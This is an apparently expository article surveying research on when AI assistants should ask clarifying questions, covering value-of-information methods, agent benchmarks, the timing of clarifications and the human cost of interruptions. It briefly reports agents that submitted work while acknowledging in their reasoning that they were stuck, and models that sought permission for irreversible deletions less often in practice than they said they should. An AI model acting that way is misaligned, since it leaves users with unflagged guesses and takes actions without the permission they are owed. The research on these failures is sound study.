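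Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, studies the same problem for programs that must choose which calculation to run next. Tuisov proves that information gain equals the one-step value of information when the final task is to state probabilities and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. For other tasks, picking the most informative option can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. But when losses are bounded, an option that reveals very little about what matters can't be worth very much. Information gain can therefore help an assistant discard useless questions, but it is less reliable for choosing the best of the remaining ones.

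In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured whether current language models can tell which missing facts would change the best plan. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks in which an operator knows facts missing from the records. Optimization software calculates whether each fact changes the best plan. In one task, the agent has to choose a candy blend, and the records have the wrong prices for glucose syrup and maltose. Both true prices reduce the profit, but only the maltose price changes which blend is best. The agent therefore needs to ask only about maltose, though it would need both prices to forecast the profit.

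Many relevant facts have an irrelevant look-alike. In a task about driving passengers, for example, learning that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 changes the routes, but learning that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 does not. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the look-alikes. This small preference for relevant facts disappeared on the large tasks. In the main group of large tasks, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

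Across all 43 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was impossible to carry out 58% of the time. Its average loss was 0.60, where 0 is a perfect plan and 1 an impossible one. When it had every fact from the start, its average loss was 0.03, so most of the loss came from failing to find out what it needed to know.

### How REVOIR compares asking with acting

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned the rule into a working assistant called REVOIR. It treats the conversation as an assistance game, but exact planning is out of reach when the person's intent could be anything that fits in a sentence. REVOIR uses a language model to approximate each part of the calculation and looks only one step ahead. When it has to answer an ambiguous question, it works as follows:

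1. The language model lists five possible intents in plain words and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Rescaling the scores gives the weights of the belief.
2. The model drafts an answer based on this belief, along with five candidate questions.
3. For each question, the model plays the person under each intent in turn and writes a reply. REVOIR updates its belief after each simulated reply, drafts a new answer and scores it.
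4. REVOIR scores its original draft against each intent. If the person can correct it, REVOIR also simulates a correction for each intent and scores the answer it would give next.
5. It asks the best question if V-ask is greater than V-act. Otherwise it gives the draft answer.

The two quantities in the last step are roughly

V-act = score of the draft + P(correction) × (score after a correction − cost of the correction)

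V-ask = average V-act after a reply − cost of the question and reply

REVOIR estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the largest weight in the belief. For the two hotels, this probability is 0.3, so V-act is 0.7 + 0.3(1 − k), the same as before. The estimated probability is too high when one answer would satisfy several intents.

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One of the examples Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or a later version. A language model played a person with one reading in mind, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B:

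| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions + corrections, when allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct (writes out its reasoning before each action) | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Asks until its belief is concentrated enough | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.54 |
| REVOIR's method with information gain as the goal | 6.9 | 0.52 | 6.8 + 1.3 | 0.57 |
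| REVOIR | 4.4 | 0.55 | 2.2 + 1.3 | 0.57 |

The last two rows use the middle of seven settings for how many words the person will tolerate. They are the most useful comparison because the two methods differ only in their objective. When corrections were impossible, using the value of information led to a slightly better score with fewer questions. When corrections were possible, it led to about the same score with less than half the interaction.

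REVOIR was the only method that began relying on corrections instead of questions. Its total fell from 4.4 to 3.5 when the person could correct it, while the totals for the other interactive methods rose. But at the tightest word limit, REVOIR's total also rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, even though it asked only half as many questions.

The differences in score are small. A model that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.62, which was 0.13 more than answering blindly. REVOIR gained a little under half of that 0.13 without corrections and a little over half with them. Plain ReAct scored nearly as well, so REVOIR's main benefit on this task was fewer interruptions.

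More reasoning didn't lead to better decisions about whether to ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked very few clarifying questions, and its scores improved little and unevenly. Two other small models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, behaved similarly. The researchers think the models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers instead of to check whether they had understood the question.

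Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also dealt with ambiguity by covering several interpretations in one answer. When it was asked about Santa and couldn't ask for clarification, it listed the actors from five versions of the story. With at least a low level of reasoning, these direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. They benefited from scoring that didn't penalize length, but a list of five names is also a reasonable reply to someone who forgot to mention the year. Listing the possibilities is less useful when an assistant has to choose one, such as when it books a hotel.

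### Making breakfast for someone with 14 preferences

The second test used a benchmark of household tasks from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025). An agent prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen, which it observes and controls through text. The eight tasks are short requests such as "prepare an omelet for breakfast." Each of the 16 simulated people has about 14 preferences, of which five or six apply to a given task. For example, a person might want non-dairy milk or want drinks served before food. A language model plays the person and answers the agent's questions, and small programs check which preferences the agent satisfied.

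The results below are for people whose preferences the agent had not seen before. All the methods use Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO (fine-tuned to ask) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with other people's preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
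| Has the person's full list of preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR scored 56–59% and Reflection-DPO 44%, and that REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions. The 59% comes from people whose own preference lists were among the examples in REVOIR's prompt, so the fairer comparison is 56.0% for REVOIR with 42.9% for Reflection-DPO. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the other methods' results from Patel and colleagues' paper instead of running those methods again.

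It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the rule for asking. REVOIR's best version tracked each preference separately, with its own probability. Versions that tracked complete lists of preferences satisfied only 33–36% of preferences when they had no examples, about the same as ReAct. Unlike in the first experiment, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't test separate tracking with another rule for asking.

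REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, because one-step planning is hard to apply when questions and actions alternate. The breakfast results are therefore evidence that it helps to choose good questions before acting, but they don't show a benefit from learning partway through a task.

### Training a model to ask

Reflection-DPO, the fine-tuned method in the table, trains the model to decide whether to ask. Patel and colleagues start with two copies of the same language model, a teacher that has the full list of the person's preferences and a student that doesn't know them. The training procedure compares their actions at each step of a task. When the actions differ, the student has to write a question that would have helped it predict the teacher's action. For example, if the student pours milk on the cereal but the teacher adds almonds first, the student might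 write "Do you want any toppings?"

If the question raises the probability the student assigns to the teacher's action by enough, the question becomes the preferred response for that step. Otherwise, the preferred response is usually the teacher's action. The researchers then train the student to favor these responses over its original ones using direct preference optimization (DPO), a version of RLHF that doesn't need a separate reward model.

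A student trained without the questions, on the teacher's actions alone, satisfied only 16.5% of new people's preferences, well below a model that never asks. The teacher has the list, so it has no reason to ask about toppings, and a student that copies it learns to act as if it had the list too.

The method rewards a question for changing what the student would do, which is close to the value of information, but it includes no penalty for asking. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model asks more than it needs to. The method also may not transfer well to other tasks. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted it to ambiguous questions, the trained model scored 0.45, below the score for answering at once. They suspect that the questions it learned to ask helped predict a short reference answer but didn't help it write a full one.

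CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues, 2025) is one of a group of methods that reward a message for the quality of the assistant's later responses, so a clarifying question can be rewarded for the better answer it leads to. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, such methods typically treat the burden on the user as fixed, so adjusting to a busier person would require retraining. REVOIR takes this burden as an input but uses far more computation for each decision. With Llama-3.1-8B, it needed between 11,000 and 22,000 tokens (word fragments) per ambiguous question, compared with 2,600 for ReAct.

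### People who only say "no"

Language models played the people in all of these experiments except Tang and colleagues' human study. Real people are less consistent than these simulated users, whose scripts can be very specific. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes the script for a 2026 method that teaches models to ask. The simulated user must reply in under 20 words, give only the detail requested and push back on vague questions.

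Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would fix it. A language model playing the operator with a simple prompt did this in only 7% of its replies.

The amount of information in each correction matters for any assistant that relies on corrections. When there are only two possible hotels, "no, not that one" identifies the right one, but with five equally likely hotels it rules out only one. If the person names the right hotel after a wrong booking, the assistant can expect 0.8 corrections. If the person only says no, it can expect two, because the right hotel is equally likely to come up on any of the five attempts. Asking is then better whenever its burden is less than 2k, rather than 0.8k.

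Corrections also depend on people noticing mistakes, and simulated people may be worse at this than real people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine annotators read REVOIR and ReAct conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The annotators agreed with the simulated person in 72 of 89 cases, but the simulated person had accepted seven of the 15 answers that the annotators found unsatisfactory. The numbers are small, and the annotators were judging answers to somebody else's question.

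In another check, the simulated person gave a reply such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time, which REVOIR's model of the person did not account for. REVOIR's advantage largely held up. The researchers say testing with real users is an important next step.

### Looking only one question ahead

REVOIR and the agent from Dong and colleagues both value a question as if the assistant would act right after the answer, which can make them stop asking too early. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, point out that it may take several observations to justify a change of action, so each can look worthless on its own.

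In the hotel example, suppose the person can't remember either hotel's name, and the assistant can only ask indirect questions, such as whether the trip is for work or who else is coming. Each answer independently points to the right hotel 65% of the time. One answer that points to the beach raises its probability from 30% to 44%, which isn't enough to change the booking, so a single question has no value. Two such answers raise it to 60%, which is enough. With L = 1, the pair is worth about 0.08. If each question carries a penalty of 0.03, the assistant should be willing to ask both, but an assistant that looks only one question ahead won't ask the first.

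A question can also help by showing what to ask next. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives a medical example in which one test reveals nothing about the disease but identifies which other tests would be informative. The test therefore has a positive value if we look two steps ahead, but zero if we look only one step ahead.

Considering every sequence of questions is impractical because the number of sequences grows exponentially. Heckerman and colleagues propose a shortcut for when no single question seems worth asking. The system ranks the questions, then checks whether the best two are worth asking together, then the best three, and so on. This shortcut may not always be necessary. They cite a 1968 study in which a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease lost little accuracy by looking only one step ahead.

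### Setting the cost

Someone has to choose the rule's penalty for each question, in the same units as the reward. Dong and colleagues use a fixed penalty per question and call it a first approximation to people's real burden. Measuring that burden requires experiments with human users. REVOIR's penalty for ambiguous questions depends on message length instead. In the main setting, it applies only to messages longer than 100 words from the assistant or 50 from the person, so the assistant can ask short questions without penalty, up to the test's limit of ten.

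On the breakfast task, each question carried a penalty of 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, so even 22 questions would subtract only about one percentage point. REVOIR stopped after about two, although a model with the full list of preferences did 9.5 points better. It probably underestimated how much further answers would help, though planning mistakes may account for part of the gap. Its short conversations are good for the user, but the penalty is too small for them to be the result of carefully weighing the user's time.

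Errors can also go the other way. Dong and colleagues varied the cost per question in their guessing games and compared their agent with the best of several simpler strategies, which they had tuned separately for each cost:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best simpler strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
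| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) |

If its estimates were accurate, the agent would do at least as well on average as one that acts at once, because it asks only when it expects the gain to exceed the penalty for asking. The result in the last row therefore means that the agent overestimated how much its questions would help. The estimates came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. When the penalty for asking is high, a simple rule against asking can be safer than relying on inaccurate estimates.

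A single cost also leaves out timing. Changing a hotel booking may take a few taps before the cancellation deadline but cost one night's room rate after it, so both k and the value of a question can change while the assistant works. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measures this effect in longer tasks.

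## How the value of a question changes as the task proceeds

Suppose the trip assistant doesn't know whether the traveler has to be in Lisbon by Friday. If it asks before booking anything, it can plan the whole trip around the answer. The answer is much less useful once the assistant has bought a nonrefundable ticket for Saturday. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* proposes a simple model of how a question's value declines during a task and tests it on language-model agents.

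### The commitment model

The model divides what an agent needs to know into four kinds of information. The goal is what the agent should produce, such as a spreadsheet file. The input is where to find the data. Constraints are rules the result must follow, such as a price limit. Context is background knowledge, such as what a company means by a "qualified lead." If one of these is missing at the start and the answer arrives at time t, then

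value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the agent's commitment, the fraction it has already done of the work that depends on the missing information. An answer worth 0.6 at the start is worth at most 0.4 once the agent has done a third of that work. It may be worth less, because fitting a new fact into partly finished work also takes effort.

The researchers expected an agent to become committed to a guess at different speeds, depending on whether the guess was about the goal, a data source or a constraint. Nearly every step depends on the goal, so a wrong guess about it does damage from the beginning. Fewer steps depend on a particular data source, and the agent may find the source by looking around. The agent can fail to notice a constraint until after breaking it.

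The model has two weak points. Its formal definition measures C(t) as a share of the actions taken so far, so an agent whose first action depended on the goal would count as fully committed after that action. Measuring it as a share of the whole task's work, as above, makes more sense. The limit also assumes that the agent cannot redo anything. That holds for buying a nonrefundable ticket, but a coding agent can rewrite a function it wrote earlier.

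### Supplying the missing fact partway through

The researchers tested the model using 84 tasks with some information removed. Thirty-six came from MCP-Atlas, which tests how agents use software tools; 30 came from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and 18 came from SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software repairs.

A message from the user supplied the missing fact at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the run, for example "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions. The researchers based these percentages on the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. For comparison, they ran each task with either full instructions from the start or the fact missing throughout.

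GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three benchmarks, while DeepSeek V3.2 worked only on MCP-Atlas. There were three attempts per condition, for a total of 6,048 runs. Each score below is the share of task-model pairs with at least one success in three attempts.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
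| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
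| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Timing mattered most for goals on MCP-Atlas. One task was to provide data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and without further details the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When the clarification arrived 10% of the way through the run, they produced the CSV file the user wanted. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

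On MCP-Atlas, scores for missing inputs fell more slowly. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and often find the right one, so it depends less on the answer.

Compared with never supplying the fact, a goal answer at 30% of the run added 10 percentage points and an input answer added 3. At 50%, the goal answer added 4 and the input answer still added 3. The goal answer lost more mainly because it had more value to lose. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that goal answers lose nearly all their value after 10% of the run, while input answers keep theirs until about halfway. The samples are also small, and the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 represents five of 18 task-model pairs.

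Agents also waste more work when answers come late. The researchers counted how many of the actions taken before the message did not appear in the run with full instructions. On SWE-Bench Pro, this number rose from 0.7 when the message came 10% of the way through to 10.4 when it came 90% of the way through. Some of those actions were useful exploration, so the figures are upper limits on the wasted work.

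### Whether a late answer is worse than none

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that any kind of answer arriving after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The full results contradict this. Of the 22 scores for answers at 70% or 90% of the run, 12 are higher than the score with no answer, four are equal and six are lower.

The best evidence for the claim is the input row for MCP-Atlas, where an answer at 90% gave 0.25, compared with 0.33 for no answer, a difference of about two task-model pairs. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints beat no answer by 12 to 35 points. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say that earlier is better but there is no sharp cutoff.

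Timing may matter less for code because code is easy to rewrite. But some of the SWE-Bench Pro repairs took only one action with full instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same point in those repairs. This makes the benchmark's scores look less sensitive to timing than they would be on longer tasks.

A late answer could still do harm. In one office task, the user said halfway through that all figures in a budget report should be in thousands. Agents tried to rescale the finished report and sometimes introduced rounding errors. The pass rates don't reflect this, because no agent completed any of the office tasks that had a missing constraint, even when given full instructions.

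### Asking too early

The experiment favors early answers because the user's message always contains exactly the fact the agent needs. A real agent has to work out what to ask, and at the start it may not know enough to do that.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) has 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps in the information provided that an agent can't fill by searching or guessing. Many of these gaps become visible only after the agent has started work. For example, a request may mention a school's "overall" rating, which seems clear until the agent finds seven similar rating columns in the database.

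On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. The drop was smallest for contradictory instructions, which an agent can often spot in the request itself.

An early question may also be unnecessary because the agent would soon have found the answer. Let V(t) be the value of knowing a fact at time t, c the burden of asking about it, and q the chance that the agent finds it by looking first. Asking at once is worth V(0) − c. Looking first, then asking only if the search fails, is worth V(t) − (1 − q)c. Looking first is therefore better when

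q × c > V(0) − V(t)

In the earlier hotel example, the answer was worth 0.6 when the wrong hotel had a value of −1. Suppose the question has a burden of 0.1 and there is a 50% chance that the traveler's calendar lists the hotel. Checking the calendar before asking saves 0.05 on average. If the answer's value falls in proportion to the work committed, the assistant should check first as long as this commits it to less than about 8% of the work that depends on the answer. Reading a calendar commits it to none of that work, but buying a train ticket to the hotel's neighborhood might commit it to a lot. A sensible order would be to read what is available, ask about what is still unclear, and then start making changes.

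### Asking too much and too little

The 84 tasks in the timing experiment came from a larger set of 285 incomplete tasks that Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created in *LHAW*. The researchers removed information from complete instructions, then ran agents to see whether it mattered. Agents always failed on some tasks without the missing fact, but reliably inferred it on others, which the researchers call benign.

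Allowing questions helped, but how much depended on the kind of work. The table averages the pass rates of the models tested on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Full instructions | Information missing, no questions | Information missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking more questions did not always lead to better results. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Both gained 32 percentage points, but Sonnet 4.5 gained more than twice as much per question. On the 20 benign MCP-Atlas tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 95% of the time without questions and 85% with them. That is a difference of only two tasks, but it shows there was little to gain by asking.

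Asking too little can be harder to notice, because the agent still delivers something. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, even though its pass rate fell from 87% to 73% when information was missing. The wording of a request also affects whether an agent notices a gap. On office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass rate of 19% when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file", compared with 30% when the detail was deleted. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages a confident guess, whereas a missing detail may be easier to notice.

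HiL-Bench penalizes both mistakes. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a real gap. The benchmark combines them as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. These were the results on the database tasks for models available in early 2026:

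| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

Programming was harder, and the best model passed only 9.4% of those tasks. Trinh and colleagues think that models fall back on common programming habits there, so they don't notice that they are guessing. But noticing a gap isn't always enough. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

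Training can improve a model's questions. Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, was trained with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received a reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Recall and precision improved on new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming.

### When agents ask without being forced

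The timing study also included 300 sessions in which agents could ask questions at any time. Three models, all from late 2025, each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks. Their prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it.

GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and never more than once per session. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers consider these questions too late for missing goals, but they base this mainly on the MCP-Atlas results. On the office tasks, supplying the goal partway through made no clear difference, regardless of when it was supplied. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2, although it asked less often and later.

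These rates depend heavily on the setup. Pu and colleagues measured the same three models on tasks from the same office benchmark:

| Model | Asked, in *LHAW* | Asked, in the 300 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 0% |

The choice of tasks and the surrounding software differed, so these numbers say little about how often a model asks in general.

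Instructions can have an even larger effect. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks, first with standard settings and then with instructions that pushed them to ask questions. With GPT-5.5, the pass rate of OpenAI's Codex rose from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. With Claude Opus 4.7, the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code than to a general instruction to ask.

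The same study found that, in the software HiL-Bench normally uses, GPT models tended to ask early and Claude models tended to explore first. GPT-5.5 explored more before asking when it ran in Codex instead.

### What newer models do

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen quickly. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4. The tasks are almost impossible to pass without asking questions, so the newest models must be finding many more of the gaps. The prompt does help, because it tells them that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they can't resolve.

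Questions about personal preferences remain difficult. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 130 tasks in a simulated iPhone with a record of 3,051 past events. Each missing detail was either something the agent could infer from the record, such as the user's usual restaurant, or something only the user knew, such as how many people were coming to dinner. The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required actions but completed only 48% of tasks exactly as the user wanted. It asked about 44% of the details that only the user knew.

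Some agents never recognized that they had a choice to make. When the user asked for a round trip without giving dates, one agent accepted the dates the app had already filled in. Agents were more responsive to visible obstacles, such as the user's preferred option being unavailable, which led them to ask more than twice as many questions as usual.

Ning and colleagues then added a step before the task in which the agent looked through the request and the record, listed what was still unclear, and asked the user about it. The agent could still ask questions later.

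| Model | When it could ask | Tasks completed correctly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | During the task | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Before and during | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | During the task | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | Before and during | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the order suggested above, which is to read, ask, then act. It worked, although more than half of what Sonnet 5 asked for was unnecessary. The new step also included an instruction for the agents to look for gaps, so the gain may come from that as much as from the timing.

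Asking a question before acting doesn't always help. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play 44 people making requests in their own words. Nine agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions were about something the person had left out. When the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average score on these requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421.

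The two results are compatible. In *iPrefBench*, many tasks depended on a detail that only the user could supply. In *PersonaCUABench*, details people left out fully explained only 17% of the cases where an agent did worse than it had with the original instructions. In 60% of those cases, the agent tried to do what the person asked but got it wrong, which an extra question at the start does little to prevent.

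### Permission just before an action

Sometimes an agent has all the facts but still needs permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving an image to the trash is a reasonable way to follow the instruction, because the user can restore the image for 30 days, but deleting it permanently needs the user's permission. In the commitment model, C(t) stays at zero until the deletion and then jumps to one, so the agent can wait to ask until just before deleting the image.

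Ten models judged a proposed action in each of 48 such scenarios, and also carried out the tasks themselves with simulated tools. All ten chose to ask less often when carrying out the tasks, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because a model that chooses its own action may pick one that doesn't need permission. Even so, a model's answers about when it should ask don't reliably predict how often it will.

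## What questions and interruptions cost the person

The rule for deciding whether to ask subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each answer. Researchers have mostly chosen that penalty themselves, such as the 0.0005 per question on the breakfast task. Pu and colleagues group the real burden into interruption, delay and lost trust. An interruption takes time to answer and recover from, and it can be stressful. Delay is the time the agent spends blocked, waiting for a reply. The person may lose trust if constant questions make them doubt that the agent can do the job.

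### What interruptions do to people

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. Sixteen students edited documents, summarized news clips and searched for publications online. In three out of four trials, they had to read the start of a news story in a full-screen pop-up and pick a title for it.

To choose when to interrupt, the researchers had 25 other people watch recordings of similar work and mark where one step ended and another began. A good moment was just after the student corrected a spelling mistake, and a bad one was while the student was typing the correction. Bailey and Konstan (2006) reason that finishing a step frees mental resources before the next step needs them.

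Participants rated their annoyance 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best. The paper's introduction gives this difference as a 56% reduction, which would be a much larger gap. Participants also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work at the best moments, which is the study's nearest measure of trust. Annoyance did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the best moments and random ones, so the evidence is stronger for avoiding bad moments than for seeking ideal ones. Some of the worst interruptions also covered a video the student was trying to watch, which a question in a side window would not do.

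Timing had no significant effect on how long the main task took. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German students, played a human resources manager answering batches of 12 emails. In two of the three batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. The questions were either about staff or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

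| | No interruptions | Questions about staff | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

Not counting the time spent on the interruptions themselves, people who were interrupted finished the emails faster, with no more errors, though their emails were somewhat shorter. Mark and colleagues think they sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose, and felt more stress as a result. A developer who measured only completed work would therefore miss most of the harm. Questions on the same subject as the emails were no less stressful than questions on other subjects, so an agent can't assume that a relevant question is harmless.

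The experiment didn't measure how long people took to resume work after each question, and it isn't the source of the popular claim that this takes 23 minutes. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) describes why recovery is hard to time. A person may first save their work or finish a sentence, then deal with the alert, then drift through other programs before returning. Iqbal and Horvitz counted a task as resumed once the person had spent more than 15 seconds back in the original program. They logged 27 Microsoft employees' computer use for two weeks and found an average of 3.74 email and chat alerts an hour, so an agent's questions would add to the interruptions people already get.

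### Estimating the cost

Minutes, stress and lost trust have no common unit. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible got around this by asking people how much they would pay to avoid an interruption in different situations. The expected cost of interrupting is then

expected cost = sum over states of P(state | evidence) × cost in that state

The evidence included which program was open, whether the person was typing or facing the screen, their calendar and sounds in the room. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) reduced the person's possible states to "busy" and "not busy." One participant set the cost of an interruption at $1 when busy and $0 when not busy, so an 80% chance of being busy gave an expected cost of $0.80.

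Horvitz and Apacible's software could also forecast how soon the cost of interrupting would next be low, which matters because an agent can postpone a question. Let c(t) be the expected cost of asking at time t and V(t) the value of the answer then. Waiting is better if

c(0) − c(t) > V(0) − V(t)

Suppose an answer is worth $2.00 now but only $1.70 in 20 minutes, because by then the agent will have done some work based on a guess. If the expected cost of asking falls from $0.80 to $0.20 over the same period, waiting gives a net gain of $0.30: the $0.60 saved on asking minus the $0.30 lost in the answer's value.

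These estimates were only moderately accurate. For two people who had each labeled five hours of video of themselves, Horvitz and Apacible's software correctly classified the cost of an interruption as low, medium or high 73% and 64% of the time. Always guessing the most common level would have given 53% and 37%. Using each person's model on the other reduced accuracy to 28% and 32%, worse than always guessing the most common level. A model trained on three people's data scored 55% and 66%, but the two people it was tested on were among those three, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it would work for someone new.

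BusyBody reached 70–87% accuracy for four people after training on between 470 and 2,365 labeled moments each. It gathered many of those labels by popping up and asking whether the person was busy, which participants found somewhat annoying. An agent in a chat window can learn something similar without asking, from the time since the person's last message. Someone who sent a message five seconds ago is probably still there and thinking about the task.

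### Lowering the cost

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a question takes half a minute to answer and two minutes to recover from. Six questions asked at different times take 15 minutes of the person's time. Asked together, they take 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5 minutes, because the person has to recover only once. But batching can make the agent hold back an urgent question or include one that it could have answered itself later.

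Questions are also less disruptive at natural breaks in the person's own work. Adamczyk and Bailey suggest software that holds non-urgent messages until such a break.

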